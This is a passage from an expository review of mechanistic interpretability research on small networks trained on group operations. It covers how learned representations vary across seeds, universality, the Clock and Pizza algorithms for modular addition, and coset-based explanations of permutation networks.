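In all 56 networks, the learned representations accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variance in the embeddings and the unembedding, and removing their product terms raised the loss above that of giving every answer equal probability. The networks resembled the first S5 network in both respects.

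In a separate check, Chughtai and colleagues varied the size of the plain network on S5 from 32 to 256 hidden neurons. Small networks often failed to generalise. Those that did generalise again fitted GCR, and the team saw no effect of size on which representations the networks learned.

### What differed from seed to seed

The number of representations varied with the group, the architecture and the seed. The table gives the range over the four seeds. Its last column covers both architectures and gives the share of the variance in the logits explained by the characters of the learned representations.

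| Group | Members | Learned by plain networks | Learned by transformers | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 113 | 10–15 | 3–4 | 93–98% |
| Addition modulo 118 | 118 | 11–12 | 3–5 | 97–99% |
| D59 | 118 | 9–12 | 3–5 | 46–68% |
| D61 | 122 | 11–15 | 3–9 | 41–59% |
| S5 | 120 | 2–4 | 2 | 39–85% |
| S6 | 720 | 3–5 | 1–2 | 35–66% |
| A5 | 60 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 25–63% |

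Transformers generally learned fewer representations than plain networks, although they have more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues had not expected the number of representations to vary between seeds.

Which representations appeared also varied. For addition modulo 113, each representation is a frequency. The four transformers used 13 different frequencies between them, and only one of these occurred in two networks. For permutations the choice is smaller, so the lists are easier to compare. "Standard-sign" in the next table is the standard representation with each matrix multiplied by the permutation's sign, and 5a and 5b are two further representations of dimension 5 (different ones in S5 and S6). Each list is in the order in which the network learned its representations:

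| Network | S5 | S6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, seed 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5a | 5b, standard-sign, 5a, standard |
| Plain, seed 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard, 5b |
| Plain, seed 3 | sign, standard, 5b | sign, standard-sign, 5a, 5b, standard |
| Plain, seed 4 | sign, standard | sign, 5b, standard-sign, standard |
| Transformer, seed 1 | sign, standard-sign | 5b |
| Transformer, seed 2 | sign, standard-sign | sign, 5b |
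| Transformer, seed 3 | sign, standard | sign, 5b |
| Transformer, seed 4 | sign, standard | sign, 5b |

All eight S5 networks first learned the sign, which is easy to learn but cannot solve the task. After that, even the order of learning varied. On S6, one plain network learned the standard representation before 5b, and another learned 5b first. On addition modulo 118, the sign came first in one plain network and seventh in two others, and the fourth network never learned it.

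The representations a network has learned can also change late in training. In one S5 run, the network generalised with the standard representation and the loss levelled off, then fell again after the network learned the 5b representation around epoch 100,000. Some networks with a small hidden layer lost the sign representation late in training and gained a larger one that generalised better. A researcher who had stopped these runs earlier would have described different circuits.

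The 50 additional S5 networks, all plain, give a better idea of how often each representation occurs. The sign and standard representations were the most common, and networks most often had two representations. Standard-sign, 5a and 5b each appeared in fewer runs, at roughly equal rates. The six-dimensional representation never appeared.

Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn the simplest representations that solve the task. They measured simplicity by the number of directions a representation needs in the embedding, which for S5 is the square of its dimension. By this measure, an S5 network should not learn representations above dimension 4, and it should be equally likely to learn either of the two four-dimensional ones, standard and standard-sign. But the five-dimensional representations 5a and 5b were fairly common, and standard was more common than standard-sign.

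That preference is odd, because standard-sign separates the right answer from the wrong ones better. Both representations give the right answer a score of 4, but the best wrong answer scores 2 with the standard and only 1 with standard-sign. The networks still tended loosely towards smaller representations, which Chughtai and colleagues thought a better measure of complexity might explain. Larger representations require more weights, but they can also separate the right answer further from the wrong ones for the same total weight, so it isn't obvious which should count as simpler.

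### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai and colleagues used these results to judge two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality requires the same specific features and circuits in every network trained in a similar way, while weak universality requires only shared principles, which each network may implement somewhat arbitrarily. In their study, a feature is an irreducible representation, and a circuit is the set of weights that multiplies its matrices and takes the trace. Strong universality therefore predicts that every S5 network of the same architecture contains the same representations, but the representations differed across four seeds, which refuted the strong form. They accepted the weak form because every network's circuits seemed to belong to one family, which representation theory describes in full.

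Whether the networks show universality depends on what the term means. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it may refer to shared features, shared circuits or a shared algorithm, and that researchers rarely distinguish these. By the survey's measures, the algorithm was universal but the features were not.

Some of the variation was also inevitable. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant modulo 113 preserves the pattern of the addition table, and the right constant turns any frequency into any other. Since a network learns only from this pattern, no frequency is more likely than another, and different seeds will almost certainly produce different frequencies. One could reasonably say that such networks have the same circuit and differ only in how the numbers are labelled.

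The permutation networks are better evidence against strong universality. The standard and standard-sign representations of S5 give different traces to a swap of two objects. Any relabelling of S5 that preserves composition maps swaps to swaps, so it cannot turn one representation into the other. A transformer with the standard representation therefore contains different features from one with standard-sign.

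### The argument for a catalogue

Rejecting strong universality did not lead Chughtai and colleagues to give up on general explanations. They took up the "periodic table" of features that Olah and colleagues had imagined, and proposed to build it by reverse-engineering many networks. In their version, a network contains only a selection of the entries. The argument can be set out in four premises:

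1. Networks trained on the same task learn different selections from a common family of circuits.
2. The family is finite, and researchers can list its members.
3. The method of analysis recognises each member when a network has learned it.
4. Someone who knows the family can explain any new network trained on the task.

If all four claims are true, a catalogue of circuits explains the task in a way that no single network can. The survey supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

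#### Different selections

The survey's lists show that selections differ, but a later experiment suggests that "arbitrary" is too strong a word for S5. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) worked out before training which parts of the embedding space could support a solution. For S5, two candidates tied as the smallest, each using 16 of the 120 dimensions. A plain network learned the same one in all 20 runs. Earlier reverse engineering had found that candidate too, which suggests that it is the standard representation.

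A small change to the initial embedding could alter this default. At the start of training, each candidate holds about 13 per cent of the embedding by chance. When Jeong and colleagues raised the losing candidate's share to 18 per cent, it won in all ten runs. In eight of the 20 ordinary networks, the winning candidate finished with only 33 to 58 per cent of the embedding. These networks still generalised fully, so they probably used other representations too. For this architecture, the main representation seems fairly predictable, and the additions to it less so. In the 2023 survey, however, two of the four S5 transformers had learned the standard-sign representation without the standard one.

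#### A finite list

The family is finite because a finite group has only finitely many irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues found two of S5's six non-trivial representations in the first network they analysed. They write that studying many more models let them observe all the mechanisms, but only five appeared in their 50 runs. The sixth, the six-dimensional representation, came from the theory.

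The theory shows that this entry would work, but not that training would ever produce it. The six-dimensional representation gives the right answer a score of 6 and no wrong answer more than 1, a larger lead than either of the four-dimensional representations gives. The nearest evidence on training comes from A5, the even half of S5, where the same representation splits into two of dimension 3. Seven of the eight A5 networks learned at least one of these. But they are the smallest representations that can solve the task in A5, so this is only weak evidence that networks would learn the six-dimensional one in S5.

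The gap is wider for S6 and for addition modulo 113. S6 has ten non-trivial irreducible representations, and the eight S6 networks used only five of them, none with a dimension above 5. For addition modulo 113, the eight networks together used 42 of the 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues had already found two of the missing frequencies, 35 and 42, in the transformer they analysed. A catalogue built from these eight networks alone would have left out circuits that were known to exist.

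Without a theory, the completeness of a catalogue depends on how many networks one samples. If a circuit appears in a share p of all training runs, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Share of runs with the circuit | Missed by 4 runs | Missed by 50 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | almost never | 5 |
| 20% | 41% | almost never | 14 |
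| 5% | 81% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 96% | 61% | 299 |

So four seeds per group are enough to find common circuits but far too few to find rare ones. A circuit that never appears in 50 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 6 per cent, because at that rate 50 runs would miss it about one time in twenty. This upper limit is all we can conclude from the survey about the six-dimensional representation. For a circuit absent from four runs, the corresponding limit is 53 per cent. Jeong and colleagues got the same outcome in all 20 runs, but by the same calculation the other candidate could still win in up to 14 per cent of runs.

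These figures apply only to runs with the same architecture and training settings. A circuit that is rare in plain networks might be common in transformers, so each new setting needs its own sample. Training time soon becomes a constraint, even for toy tasks. Stander and colleagues took about 8 hours to train a single S5 network on one graphics processor and about 100 hours for an S6 network, although several networks could share a processor. At 8 hours each, the 299 runs needed to find a circuit that appears in one per cent of S5 networks would take about 2,400 hours.

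The length of the list also depends on how the circuits are described. Stander and colleagues explain the same kind of network using subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the group. S5 has seven irreducible representations, counting the trivial one, but 156 subgroups. The group of permutations of 12 objects has 77 irreducible representations and more than ten billion subgroups, which is a finite list but too long to look through.

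#### Recognising each member

An automated analysis can detect only what its designers built it to measure. The directions of the irreducible representations of S5 together fill the whole 120-dimensional space, so the analysis can describe any embedding, even a random one, as a mixture of them. Two to four representations accounted for nearly all of each S5 network's embedding, which is informative, but a different algorithm could store the same information and combine it differently.

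Chughtai and colleagues saw a sign of this themselves when they plotted the embeddings of the first S5 network in two dimensions. The permutations formed clusters that matched the cosets of a subgroup with 12 members. (A coset is the set obtained by multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed member of the group.) In other runs, the clusters matched other subgroups. They could not tell whether the clusters were meaningful, because the plotting method is partly random and the automated analysis did not measure clustering. The rival explanation by Stander and colleagues, who trained 128 S5 networks, centres on cosets.

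A stricter test is whether an explanation can guarantee how a network will perform, and the earlier explanations of S5 networks had not passed it. With a more complete explanation, Wu and colleagues could prove an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. The test is demanding because the calculation also had to be fast, and a network that fails it may still work as the explanation describes.

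#### Explaining a new network

With the catalogue, one can classify a new S5 network by the representations it has learned, using only six correlations with its logits. It is less certain how much this classification explains. Outside the two cyclic groups, the characters accounted for between 25 and 85 per cent of the variance in the logits. None of these networks fitted better than the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues had analysed in detail, at 84.8 per cent, so their main example was a favourable one. The other three plain S5 networks reached 39, 59 and 60 per cent.

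As with their first network, Chughtai and colleagues attribute the rest to imperfect multiplication and do not count it against their explanation. The losses partly support this. When they kept only the product terms of the learned representations in the hidden layer, all eight S5 networks improved, so the rest was not necessary for those networks' performance.

In the cyclic groups, where characters explained over 92 per cent of the logits, the same step raised the loss in 14 of 16 networks. The damage was small in 13 of these, where the right answer typically kept a probability of at least 96 per cent. In the other, a transformer trained on addition modulo 118, the loss rose from 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.01, equivalent to a probability of about 36 per cent for the right answer. This network relied on something missing from the list of its representations, so a good fit to the logits does not guarantee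 that the unexplained part is unimportant. The catalogue is therefore more useful for identifying a new network's components than for explaining the network fully.

### Explaining a behaviour and explaining one model

The case for a catalogue assumes that the goal is to explain a behaviour, such as how neural networks compose permutations. Such an explanation covers networks that nobody has examined yet, so one example cannot support it. But interpretability researchers often want to explain one particular network. Someone who audits a deployed model wants to know how that model works, not which circuits other seeds would have produced. If the deployed model were the S5 network with the sign and standard representations, a correct account of those two circuits would be complete without the other four entries in the catalogue.

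Olah and colleagues thought the field would have to work this way if universality were mostly false. The guarantees of Wu and colleagues also fit this goal, because each is calculated from one network's weights and holds whether or not other networks resemble it. An auditor with limited time may well do better to spend a second month on the deployed model than to spend that month on related networks.

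This position is harder to defend because deployed models change. A developer who retrains a model with a new seed may get different circuits, and the old explanation then describes a model that is no longer in use. With a catalogue, the auditor would at least know what to look for in the new model. A catalogue can also expose gaps in the original audit. If a circuit appears in several sibling networks, it is worth checking for in the deployed model, where the auditor may have missed it. But an auditor who searches only for catalogued circuits could overlook a new mechanism.

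Short of a complete catalogue, Chughtai and colleagues recommend that anyone who explains a behaviour in one model run "robustness checks" on many others, which they think may eventually matter for auditing. For language models, they suggest starting with MultiBERT, a published set of similar models trained with different seeds, and looking there for Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. If the mechanism varied, the next step would be to find out how many variants exist. Even a few extra models would help test a claim that a mechanism is typical. If half of all training runs used a different mechanism, checking four more models would give a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one that did.

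## Clock and Pizza: two proposed algorithms for modular addition (2023)

In the survey of groups, the representations varied from network to network while the algorithm seemed to stay the same. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported a more basic variation, in the algorithm itself. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two ways of computing the answer from the same circles. One, which they named the Clock, adds two angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described. The other, the Pizza, averages two points. Which one a network learned depended on settings that change neither the task nor the training data, mainly how much the network could use attention and how wide it was.

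Zhong and colleagues first compared two one-layer transformers, each trained on 80 per cent of the 3,481 pairs. One had ordinary attention, in which the weight a head gives each number depends on the input. In the other, they fixed every attention weight at 1, so its heads only add up what they carry forward from the two numbers and cannot help with multiplication. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles.

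### Adding angles or averaging points

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the difference on a clock face, using pairs that sum to 5 modulo 12, such as 2 and 3 or 9 and 8. At frequency 1, each hour is 30° further around the circle, so 2 is at 60°, with coordinates (0.50, 0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The Clock uses trigonometric identities to combine these coordinates into (−0.87, 0.50), the point for 5, at 150°. It produces the same point for every such pair.

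The Pizza starts from the same circle but takes the average of the two points, which lies inside it:

| Pair | Average point | Direction | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | (0.25, 0.93) | 75° | 0.97 |
| 1 and 4 | (0.18, 0.68) | 75° | 0.71 |
| 12 and 5 | (0.07, 0.25) | 75° | 0.26 |
| 11 and 6 | (−0.07, −0.25) | 255° | 0.26 |
| 10 and 7 | (−0.18, −0.68) | 255° | 0.71 |
| 9 and 8 | (−0.25, −0.93) | 255° | 0.97 |

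All six averages lie on one line through the centre. Each of the other answers has its own line, and neighbouring lines are 15° apart. The points closest to a given line form two thin slices on opposite sides of the disc, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

To find the answer, the network has to treat the two ends of a line as the same. Doubling the angle does this, because twice 75° is 150° and twice 255° is 510°, which is a full turn past 150°. The network can then score the answers as the Clock does.

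The doubling needs no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within about 0.17 of cos 2t. If the average point has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| approximates the first coordinate of the doubled point, and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 approximates the second. For 2 and 3 this gives (−0.68, 0.35), a point at about 153°, and the nearest number is 5. For 9 and 8, both x and y change sign, but the absolute values stay the same, so the result does too.

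Two neurons that set negative totals to zero can compute the Pizza's absolute value exactly, with one passing on x when it is positive and the other passing on −x when x is negative. Such neurons can only approximate the product that the Clock needs, so Zhong and colleagues expected networks to learn the Pizza rather than the Clock unless attention helped them multiply.

They also traced the Pizza through the weights of a related network with no attention and two hidden layers. Almost every neuron in the first hidden layer was used for only one circle. The 44 neurons used for the first circle together closely approximated a cosine of twice the angle. Setting negative totals to zero in the second hidden layer was unnecessary. Without this step, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell slightly. The network used many more terms than the four absolute values above, but it still doubled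 the angle, as does the approximate integral that Yip and colleagues found.

### Numbers on opposite sides of the circle

With w = 2πk/n for frequency k, the two algorithms give answer c these logits:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza's extra factor is the distance of the average point from the centre. This factor is the same for every possible answer, so the correct one still scores highest, but its lead shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle. For 12 and 5, the lead is about a quarter of what it would be with the Clock.

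When two numbers are exactly opposite each other on the circle, their average can't be used to find their sum. The points for 1 and 7 are (0.87, 0.50) and (−0.87, −0.50), so their average is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, 3 and 9, 4 and 10, 5 and 11, and 6 and 12. These six pairs have six different sums, but they all have the same average on this circle.

No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle when the modulus is odd, but some come close. The network with constant attention relied mainly on frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 2, such as 5 and 7, are almost half a turn apart at frequency 44, so the extra factor there is only 0.03. The factor is 0.24 at frequency 17 and 0.95 at frequency 3, so the circle at frequency 3 supplies most of the correct answer's lead for these pairs. Other pairs are nearly opposite at frequency 3, and for those the network relies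 on the other circles.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by isolating circles, keeping only two principal components of the embedding at a time. (Principal components are the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and here each pair of them held one circle.) With a single circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of all pairs right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain differences between a and b. With the three main circles, its accuracy was far higher, at 91.4 per cent according to the paper's main text and 99.7 per cent according to a footnote. The network with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent with its first three circles, and its accuracy on a single circle did not depend on the difference between a and b. The constant-attention network was therefore running several imperfect Pizzas at once, each compensating for errors in the others.

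The network had a second remedy, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas. At twice the frequency, numbers that were opposite each other land on the same point. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are both at 60° at frequency 2, so their average is too, a full radius from the centre. The opposite direction is 240°, the position of the right answer, 8, on the original circle. For 4 and 10, the average is at 240° and the opposite direction is 60°, the position of 2. The network can therefore score each answer by how far it points away from the new average, without doubling any angle.

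Each of the three main circles had a companion of this kind. The companions alone gave 16.7 per cent accuracy, but all six circles together gave 100 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that companions form early in training, when the main circles are not yet sufficient on their own, and that weight decay later shrinks them. In another network, removing one companion after 600 epochs lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent.

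The companions can make a Pizza hard to recognise from its output. In the constant-attention network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent. For the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent and the Clock formula 85 per cent. Most neurons also had a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, and these waves raised the right answer's score just where the Pizza's factor falls to zero. The weaker waves may have survived because Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, compared with 2 in the earlier experiments.

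### Two measures for telling them apart

Examining weights by hand is too slow for hundreds of networks, so Zhong and colleagues defined two measures that a program can calculate.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the two inputs affect the logit for an answer c. The gradient for each input is a list of numbers describing how the logit responds to small changes in that input's embedding. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the gradients for a and b, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. In a Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so a small change to either one has the same effect, and the measure is close to 1. In a Clock, the effect of changing a depends on b. Differentiating the Clock's formula gives a cosine of cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

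Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs, a − b. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences, then divided by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. The ratio is near 0 if the difference largely determines the logit, as in a Pizza, and near 1 if the logit depends little on the difference.

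| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The two networks differ greatly, but the second is not a perfect Clock, since its gradient symmetricity is well above zero. Its distance irrelevance of 0.85 is also hard to interpret. An ideal Clock gives the right answer the same logit for every pair, so both standard deviations would be zero and their ratio would be undefined. The score therefore reflects how the network departs from the formula. The correct logits varied with a + b, which Zhong and colleagues had not expected, and they suspected that the final scoring step was imprecise.

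When the measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues use low distance irrelevance to identify a Pizza and high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. They say distance irrelevance typically ranges from 0 to 0.4 for Pizzas and from 0.4 to 1 for Clocks, but they use a cutoff of 0.6 when sorting their runs.

They also checked both formulas against the actual logits of the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance on each of the three main circles, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The Clock's 75 per cent is weak evidence for that formula, because the two formulas produce similar logits. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from each formula and found that either one explains 81 per cent of the variance in the other. They recommend measuring how much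 the Pizza formula adds to a fit that already includes the Clock formula. The Pizza formula added 19 percentage points for artificial Pizza logits, but at most 0.12 for their own trained networks, which they concluded were not Pizzas.

A later test was less favourable to the two measures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that both attention types lead to the same algorithm. They calculated gradient symmetricity over all 59³ combinations of a, b and c instead of 100. The two types overlapped substantially, and neither measure always separated them. The overlap alone does not show that the measures fail to distinguish algorithms, because a network with ordinary attention might have learned a Pizza.

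### How attention, width and depth change the outcome

To see where one algorithm gives way to the other, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate between 0 and 1. At rate 1 the network uses its own attention weights, at rate 0 all the weights are 1, and in between each weight is a mixture of the two. They trained one-layer transformers of width 128 at random attention rates, then varied the width from 32 to 512, and then tried networks with two to four layers. (The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each input, and the hidden layer has four times as many neurons.)

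At width 128, networks with low attention rates mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with high rates mostly learned the Clock. Zhong and colleagues call the change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. In wider networks, it occurred at a higher attention rate, and the boundary between the Pizza and Clock regions was almost a straight line. They explain that wider networks depend less on attention because the other layers gain capacity with width, while each attention weight remains a single number.

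The boundary suggested that a wide enough network might learn a Pizza even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers of width 1,024 at attention rate 1 and, after several tries, got a Pizza with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. They had drawn the boundary before training any network that wide, so this result is good evidence that the boundary reflects something real. That it took several tries suggests that the seed matters at these settings.

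Some networks had intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these were hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas, but they did not analyze the inner workings of one to check. The algorithm can also change during training. In one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared in the logits early on and gradually faded.

The main results held when Zhong and colleagues changed the neurons' activation function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings or added an equals sign to the input. But in networks with one hidden layer and no attention, it made a large difference whether they added the two embeddings or placed them side by side as one longer list. The networks with side-by-side embeddings had much higher distance irrelevance and were less likely to form clean circles. When the researchers isolated the circles of one such network, its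 logit pattern resembled the Clock's but was not the same. High distance irrelevance is therefore better evidence against a Pizza than for a Clock. The same caution applies to the networks of Sager and colleagues, which also received their inputs side by side and scored above 0.97 under every learning rule that led to generalisation.

### Networks without clean circles

The plots of Clocks and Pizzas leave out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. They kept only those with high circularity, a measure of how closely each of the first four principal components of the embedding follows a single cosine wave. The cut-off was 99.5 per cent, and the two example networks scored about 99.8 per cent. The share that passed was small, especially in deeper networks:

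| Layers | Networks with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 6% |

In some of the other networks, the numbers lay roughly along a line, and in others they followed a looping three-dimensional path like a Lissajous curve, which a point traces when its coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. Zhong and colleagues took these shapes as signs of further algorithms and left their analysis to future work. Some non-circular networks still had the low distance irrelevance and high gradient symmetricity of the Pizza algorithm.

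The shapes may partly be a product of principal component analysis. Principal components are ranked by how much the embeddings vary along them, not by frequency. If two circles are about equally strong, a component can mix waves from both, and a plot of the components then shows a tangled curve even though both circles are present. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) found that a Fourier transform revealed the circles in a modular addition embedding more clearly than principal components did. An unfamiliar shape is therefore weak evidence of an unfamiliar algorithm, and a clean circle does not identify the algorithm because Clocks and Pizzas have the same circles.

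### From a list of circuits to a map of algorithms

These results weaken the case for the catalogue that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. For modular addition, the catalogue has one entry for each frequency, so it would not distinguish a Clock from a Pizza with the same frequencies.

The survey's automated analysis would probably have missed this difference. It tested for circles in the embedding, which both algorithms have, and for logits that correlate with the Clock's formula, as a Pizza's also do. The survey's networks for modular addition fitted that formula too closely for a plain Pizza, but so did the constant-attention network of Yip and colleagues, so a close fit does not show which algorithm a network uses.

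The new results do not directly contradict the survey, however, because Chughtai and colleagues compared seeds within fixed architectures, while Zhong and colleagues mainly changed the architecture. A transformer with constant attention is close to an ordinary network without attention. It lacks a means of multiplying, so it is not very surprising that it finds another way to add. The results are stronger evidence against applying an explanation to another architecture than against applying it to another seed.

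Zhong and colleagues proposed that researchers chart an "algorithmic phase space" instead of describing single solutions. A physicist's phase diagram shows at which temperatures and pressures water is solid, liquid or gas. A chart for a learning task would have settings such as width and attention rate as its axes, and would show which algorithm training produces in each region. It would contain more information than a catalogue of algorithms because it would also show the settings at which to expect each one, as with the Pizza at width 1,024.

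The chart is reliable only if the measures behind it are, and it covers only networks with clean circles. The project took 226 days of GPU time for one task and a handful of settings, although Zhong and colleagues expect that repeating it would take much less.

The approach has since spread to other tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes four algorithmic phases in transformers that read a random sequence of states and predict the next one. In one phase, the network infers the rule behind an unfamiliar sequence from how often each state follows another. It enters this phase during training only if the training data are diverse enough. Data diversity therefore affects which algorithm the network learns, as attention rate and width do in modular addition.

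## The same permutation networks explained by cosets (2023–2024)

Chughtai and colleagues had shown that the hidden layer of an S5 network contains something that behaves like the matrix of ab, but not how its neurons could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices to get it. Stander and colleagues concluded that the neurons do not multiply these matrices. They copied the set-up, trained 128 plain networks on S5 and 100 on S6, and found that almost every neuron sorts permutations into a few classes, for example by where they send object 1. The networks then identify the product through a series of yes-or-no tests. In 2024, Wu and colleagues trained another 100 networks on S5 and argued that each of the two earlier explanations described part of a single mechanism.

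### Subgroups and cosets

In S5, the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, because doing two of them in a row, or undoing one, still leaves 1 in place. Combining each of them with one fixed permutation gives a coset. If the fixed permutation comes second and sends 1 to 3, every member of the coset sends 1 to 3. This order therefore gives five cosets of 24 permutations each, one for each place where 1 can end up.

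The order in which the permutations are done matters. Another subgroup consists of the 24 permutations that leave 5 in place. If the fixed permutation is done first, the cosets of this subgroup sort the permutations by which object ends up at 5. For example, if the fixed permutation sends 2 to 5, so does every member of its coset. The two subgroups are conjugate, meaning that relabelling the objects turns one into the other.

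The 60 even permutations also form a subgroup, whose two cosets are the even permutations and the odd ones. Apart from trivial cases, this is the only subgroup of S5 for which the cosets of a and b always determine the coset of ab. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons devoted to it. Their example neuron receives 1 from an even a and −1 from an odd a, while b contributes the opposite:

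| a | b | Sum | Output | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |

A positive output means that ab is odd. An output of 0 is ambiguous because the neuron also outputs 0 when the sum is negative, so a second neuron with the opposite signs has to detect that case. Chughtai and colleagues had found the same kind of neuron, so the two teams agree about the sign but disagree about everything else in the hidden layer.

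### A neuron that tests whether 1 goes to 5

The product ab sends 1 to 5 exactly when a sends 1 to some place k and b sends k to 5. A neuron can check this if it sorts a by where 1 goes and b by which object goes to 5. Sorting both permutations by the same cosets, such as by where 1 goes, doesn't work. If a sends 1 to 3 and b sends 1 to 4, we still don't know where ab sends 1, because that depends on where b sends 3.

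Call the place where a sends 1 k, and the object that b sends to 5 m. In the example that Stander and colleagues give, a contributes 6 − 2k to the neuron and b contributes 2m − 6, so the total is 2(m − k):

| | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| k = 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| k = 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| k = 4 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
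| k = 5 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The contributions cancel in 5 of the 25 combinations of cosets, the ones where ab sends 1 to 5. For example, if a sends 1 to 2 and b sends 2 to 5, the contributions are 2 and −2. If b sends 4 to 5 instead, the total is 4, and ab cannot send 1 to 5.

As with the sign, the neuron turns negative totals into 0. Its output is 0 in 15 of the 25 combinations, but ab sends 1 to 5 in only a third of those. Adding a neuron with all the signs reversed solves this, because the two outputs sum to 0 only when ab sends 1 to 5.

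One such test gives little information about ab, but there is a test for every pair of objects i and j. The 25 results, each showing whether ab sends i to j, form a table with exactly one yes in each row and column, which describes the permutation completely. The output weights use these results to eliminate wrong answers. If a test shows that ab does not send 1 to 5, the weights lower the logits of the 24 permutations that do. No test lowers the logit of the right answer. A wrong answer sends at least two objects to the wrong place, and its logit is lowered for each one.

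Stander and colleagues report that the unembeddings do almost exactly this. Given enough neurons, the construction also works for every other subgroup except the even permutations. Every network had at least a few neurons for the subgroups that leave one object in place, and many also used other subgroups, often with just one or two neurons each. So the selection of subgroups varies with the seed, as the selection of representations did in the earlier survey.

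### How strong the evidence for cosets is

Stander and colleagues first noticed cosets when a histogram showed that one neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values. To test all neurons, they compared each one with every subgroup of S5 or S6 (S6 has 1,455 subgroups). They added up the variance of the neuron's input within each coset and divided by its variance over the whole group. The result is 0 if the input is constant on every coset and 1 if the whole group is treated as one coset, so a subgroup helps to describe a neuron only if the result is below 1.

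Over 99.2 per cent of the neurons in the 228 networks scored below 1 for some subgroup, and the great majority of these scored below one millionth. The pattern forms during training. One neuron's score for a 20-member subgroup fell from 2.96 after 100,000 steps to under 0.00001 after 130,000.

When the researchers removed the neurons that did not fit any subgroup, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99 and 98 per cent in the other two. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if over 99.2 per cent of neurons fit, the test removes only one or two of a network's 128 neurons on average, and the network could probably do without those anyway. A stricter threshold is more informative. When the researchers removed every neuron that scored above 0.00001, the median network lost 24 of its 128 neurons, and at least three quarters of the networks still had perfect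 accuracy.

Stander and colleagues then changed the networks to test predictions from their explanation. Swapping the left and right embeddings should ruin performance, because the two sides sort permutations differently. Reversing the sign of one side's contribution should too, because the totals would no longer cancel. Reversing both should do no harm, since 2(k − m) is zero whenever 2(m − k) is. Noise that pushes the totals above zero should do more damage than noise that pushes them below, because it makes a neuron fire when the product is in the coset. If the neurons output the absolute value of their totals instead of setting negative ones to zero, each neuron becomes a complete test by itself, and the loss should fall.

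All of these predictions came true on S5. But Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53, and got the same pattern:

| Change to the network | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Left and right embeddings swapped | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Sign reversed on the left only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
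| Sign reversed on both sides | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Noise averaging +1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Noise averaging −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |
| Absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

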